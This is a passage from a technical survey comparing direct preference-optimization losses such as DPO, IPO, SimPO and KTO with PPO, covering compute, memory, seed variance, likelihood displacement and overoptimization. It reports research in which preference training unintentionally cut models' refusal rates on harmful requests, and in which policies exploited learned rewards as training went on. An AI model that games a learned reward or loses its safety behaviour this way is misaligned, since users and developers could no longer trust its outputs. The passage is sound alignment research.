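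Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates each. To make ORPO comparable to the others, they moved its fine-tuning term into a separate stage and added a $\beta$. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse, so SimPO's lead did not hold up. They mainly tested Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, and found the same pattern on math problems with Qwen 2.5.

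The choice between log-ratios and odds made little difference. A bigger factor was whether a loss compared the two responses, as DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO do, or raised the score of one and lowered the score of the other independently. Losses that compared the responses did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to biases specific to each prompt. A bias that raises the scores of both responses cancels when a loss compares them, but not when it treats them separately. KTO also treats responses separately, but it was not among the eight losses tested.

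In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five random seeds for each. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, with a lead of 4.1 points.

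The order changed at seven billion parameters, where SimPO solved 85.8% of the problems, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4% and KTO 80.2%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. Part of it came from answer formatting, since SimPO's 7B model was unusually good at writing answers in the form the scoring program expected. When Li tested the 1.5B models on harder competition problems, the difference between the best and worst of five training methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5.

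Li used the same settings for every method instead of tuning each one, which probably hurt SimPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the push falls to half strength only when the preferred response's log-probability leads by 5 per token, making its average token 148 times as likely as the other response's. Hardly any pair could reach that lead, so the loss would keep pushing on all of them with nearly constant force. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5, which with the same $\gamma$ halves the push at a lead of 0.25 to 0.2 per token.

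## How much time, memory and instability do these losses remove?

A closed-form loss takes text generation out of the training loop and needs about half as much model memory as PPO. It may not reduce the total number of responses generated, because a model still has to generate the response pairs. The evidence for improved stability is weaker. DPO avoids several ways RL can fail, but its results vary between random seeds about as much as those of well-tuned online RL.

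### SLiC-HF's costs against PPO's

Zhao and colleagues compared the compute and memory use of SLiC-HF with that of OpenAI's PPO summarization run. The sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF trains on the fine-tuned model's own summaries, ranked in advance, and the direct version trains on human comparisons of other models' summaries. In the table, $p$ is the number of parameters in the policy.

| Cost | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample and rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
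|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | Reward, value, reference | Ranking | None |
| Responses generated | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Weights in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Weights updated per step | $2p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Parallel generation and scoring | Within a batch of 512 | Over the whole training set | Not needed |
| Processed prompts reused | No | Yes | Not needed |

The $4p$ figure for PPO includes only the weights of its four equal-sized models. With gradients and Adam's optimizer state included, PPO needs 36 bytes per policy parameter and SLiC-HF needs 16, so PPO actually needs 2.25 times as much memory.

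The ranking model isn't in memory while the policy trains, but the developer has to train it first. SLiC-HF's best-known result paired a policy of 770 million parameters with a ranking model of 11 billion. With Adam, training the policy would take about 12 GB of memory and training the ranking model 176 GB. Zhao and colleagues could not use a smaller ranking model, because smaller ones did not train reliably in their setup.

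Sample-and-rank also generates about as many responses as PPO. The table's figure of 800,000 may be too low, since eight summaries for each of the paper's 123,169 training examples make about 985,000. Ranking each set of eight takes seven comparisons, or about 862,000 in total, so the amount of scoring doesn't fall much either.

PPO and sample-and-rank differ mainly in when they generate responses. PPO updates the policy after every batch of 512, so it must wait for the last response about 1,950 times. If each wait lasted 5.4 seconds, as in the earlier straggler example, the total would be 2.9 hours. In sample-and-rank, one fixed model generates all the summaries, so a GPU that finishes one can start on any other post, and the only wait comes at the end. The software can also process each post once for all eight summaries, although RL methods that sample several responses per prompt can do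 the same.

Zhao and colleagues counted the resources each method needs but did not measure running time. SLiC-HF saves more when developers repeat the training, because ten PPO runs generate ten million responses, while ten SLiC-HF runs can reuse the same one million.

The direct version generates no text for training. The ranking model ranked its summaries above human-written ones 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for sample-and-rank. But Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose when to stop training, which limited the growth in length described earlier, so the 82.9% depended on a model that the direct version is supposed to do without.

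### Memory for DPO

DPO needs 112 GB of memory for a policy with 7 billion parameters and 14 GB for the frozen reference model, or 126 GB in total. If the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities before training, DPO needs only the 112 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning. The developer then stores two numbers per pair, which take up less than half a megabyte for 60,000 pairs.

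| Method | Memory at 7B | Memory at 70B | Minimum number of 80-GB GPUs at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 2,520 GB | 32 |
| RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | 140 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DPO, reference model loaded | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| DPO, log-probabilities stored | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |

DPO uses half as much memory as PPO, but only 10% to 20% less than RL methods that have no value model. SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model, so they need 112 GB of memory without any preparation.

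These figures leave out activations and the KV cache that RL also needs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a batch of DPO pairs needs more memory for activations than a KTO batch with the same number of examples, because it contains twice as many responses.

### A training step on a cluster

On a cluster, a DPO step works like a step of supervised fine-tuning. Each group of GPUs takes its share of the stored pairs, computes their log-probabilities, runs the backward pass and averages its gradients with those of the other groups. The policy can stay split across GPUs in whatever way suits training, because the new weights don't have to be sent to a generator.

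GPUs also don't have to wait for a long response to finish generating. Batches with longer texts still take longer, but the developer knows every length in advance and can batch pairs of similar length.

Only one program needs to compute probabilities, provided that the developer also uses it for the stored reference values. If a generation engine supplied those values instead, and its log-probabilities differed by a steady 0.001 per token, the log-ratio of a 2,000-token response would be off by 2 before training began. With $\beta = 0.1$, this shifts the scaled margin by 0.2. The error in the stored values would stay fixed, whereas the mismatch in RL can grow.

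Li compared the compute used by offline and RL methods on grade-school math, with one GPU for each offline run and two for each RL run. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used about twelve times the GPU time. DPO also required compute for generation, because its pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems.

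### PPO without sampling

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified offline version of PPO, which trains on stored responses instead of sampling new ones. It matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B and was steadier than ordinary RLHF, but it was still unstable, so sampling can't be the only cause of the instability.

Matching DPO was easy for most of the models, because preference training of any kind added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The test covered four Pythia and three Llama models, ranging from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The clearest success was Llama-13B, where both methods at least matched the quality of the responses in the dataset.

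The test doesn't show how much sampling contributes to the instability, because Ethayarajh and colleagues changed several other things at once:

- They kept the reference model as the denominator of the importance ratio and allowed ratios between 0.25 and 4, instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a reference probability of 0.10 could rise to 0.40 before clipping took effect, instead of 0.12.
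- They added a KL penalty, computed only from the tokens in the data.
- They predicted values with a small separate network on top of the policy, and stopped its errors from changing the policy's own weights.

Any of these changes could explain why offline PPO was more stable than ordinary RLHF. The paper also describes the instability only in words, without counting failed runs or comparing results across random seeds.

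The fixed denominator came from *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which proposed a form of offline RL that treats the whole response as one action. Ethayarajh and colleagues credit that paper with finding that the two changes together greatly improve stability, but they adopted only the fixed denominator because RLHF traditionally gives each token its own advantage. Token-level advantages, and the value predictions behind them, are therefore a plausible source of the remaining instability. The importance ratio is another, since the loss in *Leftover Lunch* fluctuated wildly unless the ratio was clipped.

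### Variation between seeds

Rafailov and colleagues called DPO stable, but in their main comparison with PPO they varied $\beta$, not the random seed. *Leftover Lunch* measures stability more directly, with three seeds for each of 12 methods, using Llama 7B and Anthropic's dialogue data. Li also ran several methods with three seeds each, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and math problems. The table gives average reward for the dialogue runs and accuracy in percent for the math runs.

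| Study | Method | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leftover Lunch* | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| *Leftover Lunch* | DPO | 58.6 | 0.8 |
| *Leftover Lunch* | DPO without a reference model | 52.3 | 1.4 |
| *Leftover Lunch* | Its own offline RL method | 57.3 | 0.3 |
| *Leftover Lunch* | PPO | 48.0 | 0.2 |
| Li | Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 0.59 |
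| Li | DPO | 49.1 | 0.61 |
| Li | IPO | 52.2 | 0.22 |
| Li | KTO | 51.2 | 1.77 |
| Li | SimPO | 38.7 | 1.78 |
| Li | Online GRPO variant | 58.0 | 0.57 |

DPO's results varied more than supervised fine-tuning's on dialogue and about as much on math, where online RL varied no more than DPO. PPO's results varied least on dialogue, but only because they were bad every time. Its responses were a third as long as the starting model's, a result similar to the failed Llama run in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison.

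Other papers report similar spreads. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for DPO over three seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports 0.46 points for GRPO on math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 with a 7-billion-parameter one. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.32 points for DAPO, another online method, with a 9-billion-parameter model.

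All these figures come from settings that the researchers had already chosen. They don't measure how often a developer's first attempt fails.

A software bug can also hide the variation. Li's first three DPO runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored exactly 51.18% because the training code never passed the chosen seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which divides the data among GPUs. Every run therefore saw the data in the same order. The table uses the runs that Li repeated after fixing the bug. In the larger comparison of 20 DPO variants, 12 still had identical final losses under all five seeds, so the spreads reported there are less reliable.

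Two DPO runs of a three-billion-parameter model with different random seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4% under strict marking. Much of that gap may come from formatting, because the untrained model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking.

Closed-form training can also be unstable. Three of Li's 20 variants had erratic or exploding losses, with one loss reaching 84, though two of the three scored slightly higher than DPO. CISPO, an online method, did much worse, scoring 5.2% when the untrained model scored 31.2%. None of the 20 variants scored below the untrained model at that model size.

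### Sensitivity to settings

Rafailov and colleagues reported good results from DPO with almost no tuning. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) supports this on paraphrase recognition, an easy task, where changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made only a modest difference.

Elsewhere the learning rate has mattered a lot, and published defaults don't always carry over. For ORPO on math, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that the original recommended rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ did serious damage, and got its best result at a sixteenth of that rate. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that SimPO learned nothing at its usual rate of $10^{-6}$ and needed twice that rate. For KTO with $\beta = 0.1$, the same paper cites the TRL library's advice not to exceed $10^{-6}$, but Ethayarajh and colleagues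 recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$.

Tuning $\beta$ is awkward because it does two jobs. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. But $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller value slows learning, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains. Suppose training effectively stops once a pair's gradient weight falls to $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ and solving for the margin $m$ gives

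$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, the final margin is 9 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 29 for $\beta = 0.1$. It peaks at 56 for $\beta = 0.023$ (about $4.6\tau$) and falls to zero for $\beta = 0.01$, because the weight is already at the threshold when training starts. Lowering $\beta$ to let the policy move further can therefore leave it almost unchanged.

Researchers usually deal with this by trying many values. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tested seven values of $\beta$ for DPO, then four learning rates for each of the best two, for a total of 15 runs. SimPO took 20 runs because it also has a target margin to tune. If an RL run takes 46 times as much computing time as a DPO run, as in Li's smallest experiment, all 15 DPO runs together take about a third as much as one RL run, and RL has settings to tune as well.

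Some variants adjust $\beta$ automatically. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two, but each adds a new setting. One of them, β-DPO, was among the three variants that trained unstably in Li's comparison.

### The cost of pairs

Developers who can't reuse a public preference dataset have to pay to generate and label response pairs before DPO training starts. RLHF has a similar cost because its reward model also needs labeled pairs.

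Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measured how much a model's preferences varied across pairs of responses to the same prompt. They proved that prompts with little variation can produce only small DPO gradients. Using the original labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, they got better results from the 10% of prompts with the most variation than from the full dataset. Finding those prompts requires generating several responses to each candidate prompt and comparing them with a model, so the method saves labels but requires more generation.

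## What goes wrong when only the margin is trained?

Margin losses depend on the gap between two responses, not on how likely either one is. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may be much worse.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and the dispreferred response by 15. The margin relative to the reference model is then 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$, even though the preferred response is now about 148 times less likely.

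Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must gain what these two lose. Suppose each response is a single word, and the preferred word starts at 60% and the dispreferred one at 30%. After the change above, the preferred word is at 0.4% and the dispreferred one is close to zero. The other words together rise from 10% to 99.6%, though the dataset contains no judgments of them.

### Why the preferred response can fall

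A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = |g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The preferred response's log-probability falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is large enough. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred response's falls by 3, so the margin still grows by 2. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also links the direction of the change to how similar the gradients are. In its example, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell.

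Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. They produced it with prompts that each contained a statement and asked the model to say in a single token whether it agreed. After briefly fine-tuning the model on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

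| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses, as in the last row, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. IPO gave similar results.

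A simplified model shows how "Yes" can gain when the pair contains only "No" and "Never". A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the token's vector by an internal vector for the text so far. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. If each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never", then preferring "No" to "Never" gives a difference of +1. A step of +1 changes the scores by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never", so "No" gains 1 on "Never" while falling 4 further behind "Yes".

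For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. The score is $S_w \cdot S_l - |S_w|^2$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses. This is the expression above with the sign reversed. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

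### How DPO made models refuse less often

Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of them.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The only aim of the training was refusal, so the models were not trading safety for helpfulness. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant responses.

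The remedy was to remove pairs of similar responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less. Filtering requires discarding most of the data, because the refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses may still contain useful information, even if a margin loss is the wrong way to extract it.

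Later work found displacement in ordinary training too. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that in reasoning tasks, DPO widened the margin late in training mainly by suppressing wrong answers, while the implicit reward of correct answers stopped growing.

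### When the fall is harmless

It is normal for the preferred responses to lose some probability during training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they are typical of its outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out that the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is then about $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. Almost any movement away from the reference model therefore lowers this average.

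Song, Swamy and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the reference model's outputs resemble the preferred and dispreferred responses combined. In that case, only the average likelihood over both has to fall, and the likelihood of the preferred responses could still rise.

They also show that a fall in the preferred response's probability can be desirable when the best response is missing from the dataset. In their example, a policy scores three responses by two features: A has features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and C has (0, 1). Each starts at a probability of one-third. The dataset compares only B and C, and people prefer B, so DPO raises the weight of the first feature and lowers that of the second. If each weight changes by 1, A rises to 66.5%, B falls to 24.5% and C falls to 9.0%. This is good if A is the best response, as the features suggest, but A would rise just as much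 if it were the worst.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Training can widen the margin and still leave the preferred response less probable than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

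On held-out pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, four public chat models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfectly optimizing the DPO or RLHF objective would have given at least 67% without the length adjustment, and usually more than 90%.

The models also still ranked many of their training pairs in the wrong order. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. At the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

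DPO can leave a pair misranked because the reference model's error can be much larger than the change DPO makes. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is higher for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one by $c$. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's loss is below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from its initial value of 0.693 to about 0.437 for $c = 6$, 0.127 for $c = 20$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. Large gaps are more likely between long responses, and the pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

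Unlike DPO, *FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight of pairs the model struggles to rank, and reports better results.

Ranking accuracy can rise without responses getting better. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose together. Later, accuracy and test loss kept improving while the win rate fell.

### When more training makes responses worse

RLHF has a similar problem, called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using one reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels and optimized responses against the second. Too much optimization can lower the responses' scores from the first model.

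DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same overoptimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model overoptimized most.

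The win rates fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results support a rise and fall more strongly than this particular formula.

Developers can't find the peak win rate by watching the loss. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. In the Llama runs by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two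 and 34.7% after four.

IPO's target margin helped keep its KL divergence lower than DPO's at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no overoptimization. But the target can't prevent displacement, because it fixes only the gap between the two responses. With a target of 5, IPO's loss is zero even if the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the other's by 10.

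### Length drift

Longer responses are one form of overoptimization. When SLiC-HF was trained directly on human comparisons, its summaries kept getting longer while the loss fell. Even the version that Zhao and colleagues selected with the ranking model averaged 41.0 words, compared with 23.6 for the fine-tuned starting model and 27.1 for human-written summaries.

Another model, which Zhao and colleagues only fine-tuned on the preferred summaries from the same data, averaged 31.2 words. This suggests the SLiC-HF policy's summaries were much longer than the examples. They suspect this happened because the policy trained on other models' summaries, which differed from its own. The sample-and-rank version, which used the fine-tuned model's own summaries, settled at about 38 words.

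Controlling length doesn't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved the length-adjusted win rate, but the model still overoptimized, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when the KL divergence was small.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

A fixed dataset gives no direct information about responses outside it, so two policies can have the same DPO loss even if one of them often writes such a response.

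Song, Swamy and colleagues show that even a tiny error in the learned rewards allows this. In their counterexample, the reference model writes only A and B, and DPO learns their rewards almost perfectly. Suppose both implicit rewards are too low by the same small amount $u$. The margin between A and B is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But because a response's log-ratio is its implicit reward divided by $\beta$, the probabilities of A and B are both $e^{-u/\beta}$ times their optimal values.

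The optimal probabilities add up to 1, so the policy has $1 - e^{-u/\beta}$ left over for C. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Error in both rewards | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 39.3% |
| 0.10 | 63.2% |

The reference model assigns zero probability to C, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. The proof also works for IPO.

This shows that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training will produce it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether it does with a small neural network that chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence and then trained it on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

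The DPO objective can improve while the policy gets worse, even when the starting model generated all the responses in the dataset. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which the policy switches to a much worse response that the starting model never generated.

Pipano and colleagues explain displacement in a related way, by showing that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective that penalizes changes only to the probabilities of stored responses. If $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one, its penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The best policy under that objective therefore cuts every stored response to at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

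SquaredPO instead uses the loss $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The probability of preferred responses still fell, but by less than with DPO, and only 4.21% of the responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling in every later one. The win rate stayed at about 51% for four epochs, so SquaredPO prevented DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model.

### Adding a likelihood term

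Another remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this combination RPO and justify it theoretically. They look for the policy that does best under the least favorable reward model that still fits the preference data reasonably well. Such a reward model can give low rewards to responses that the data barely cover, so a policy that favors those responses may score poorly. Under certain conditions, this problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a fine-tuning term.

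Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B. DPO's loss is lowest when B's probability is zero, no matter how the policy divides the rest between A and C. The added term favors giving all the remaining probability to A. More generally, the theory guarantees that the policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs, but only relative to policies whose responses the data cover well.

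Liu, Lu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about seven billion parameters each. RPO kept the preferred responses more likely than DPO did. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With only 150 comparisons each, neither result is clearly different from chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

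*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the added term makes training sensitive to its settings and often dominates the loss. DPOP, a variant that penalizes the policy only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model, had shortcomings similar to DPO's.

DPOP also fails when the dataset compares some pairs of responses far more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues tested their three-response example with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses but only five of each of the other two pairs. DPO, IPO and DPOP all made the best response the least likely.

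### Combining policies and sampling again

Barla and colleagues point out that existing guarantees often assume that the reference model generated the data, or that the developer has another policy whose responses the data cover well. These assumptions can fail when the responses come from closed models such as GPT-4. Their method, PEPO, instead trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and favors responses they agree on.

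PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, then rescales these minimums to add up to 1. This description leaves out a correction for each policy's overall scale. Suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, and another 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05. The minimums are 0.40 and 0.02, so the first policy's 0.30 for the second response has no effect. PEPO outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, the proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, and generating a response requires all the policies.

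HyPO, proposed by Song, Swamy and colleagues, combines DPO with a KL penalty on new samples. It also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model, smaller than the one described earlier, reducing its KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raising its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%.

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B on general chat data. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. But on Reddit summaries, HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO.

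## Do models trained this way match models trained with RL?

Models trained with DPO on a fixed dataset usually score lower than models trained with well-tuned RL, though the gap varies from under a point to cases where the DPO model fails completely. Much of the gap disappears when developers apply the same DPO loss to new responses from the model being trained. So the closed-form update itself seems to lower scores only slightly, at least in chat and math.

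### The DPO paper's evidence

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models with at most six billion parameters. The most controlled test used movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, mostly varying how strongly each method kept the policy close to the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

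DPO and PPO have the same objective, so a perfectly optimized PPO run with the true reward could not have done worse than DPO. PPO therefore fell short of the optimum in this experiment, even after the researchers had normalized its rewards and tuned its settings.

The Reddit summarization experiments used GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't.

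The dialogue test had a weak baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature (how random the output is) that made it better than the base version of Pythia 2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they had a fine-tuned model write 128 responses to each prompt and a reward model pick the best. DPO did about as well or better, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good PPO run.

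### PPO's defenders in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO had looked weak because of poor settings. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts passed. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, and basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

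They then compared the tuned PPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which alternates between DPO training and generating new pairs.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, average reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
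| CodeContest, harder problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B. On CodeContest, a policy trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset was writing meaningless fragments of code after one epoch. This may be an extreme case of the likelihood displacement described earlier.

The comparison somewhat favors PPO, because Xu and colleagues refined PPO's algorithm but mainly varied DPO's data and starting model. Those choices greatly affected DPO's results in the safety test. DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated data. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of 2.46. The DPO result in the table also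 leaves out pairs in which both responses were safe, which made the policy safer but much less helpful. Starting from the same safety-tuned model, PPO outperformed all these versions, with 99.6% safe responses and a helpfulness score of 4.47.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison at the Allen Institute for AI, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five preference datasets. DPO learned directly from each dataset, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

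The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with comparisons from the public website Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. Increasing the size of PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters helped mainly in math, raising accuracy on grade-school problems from 53% to 58% but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

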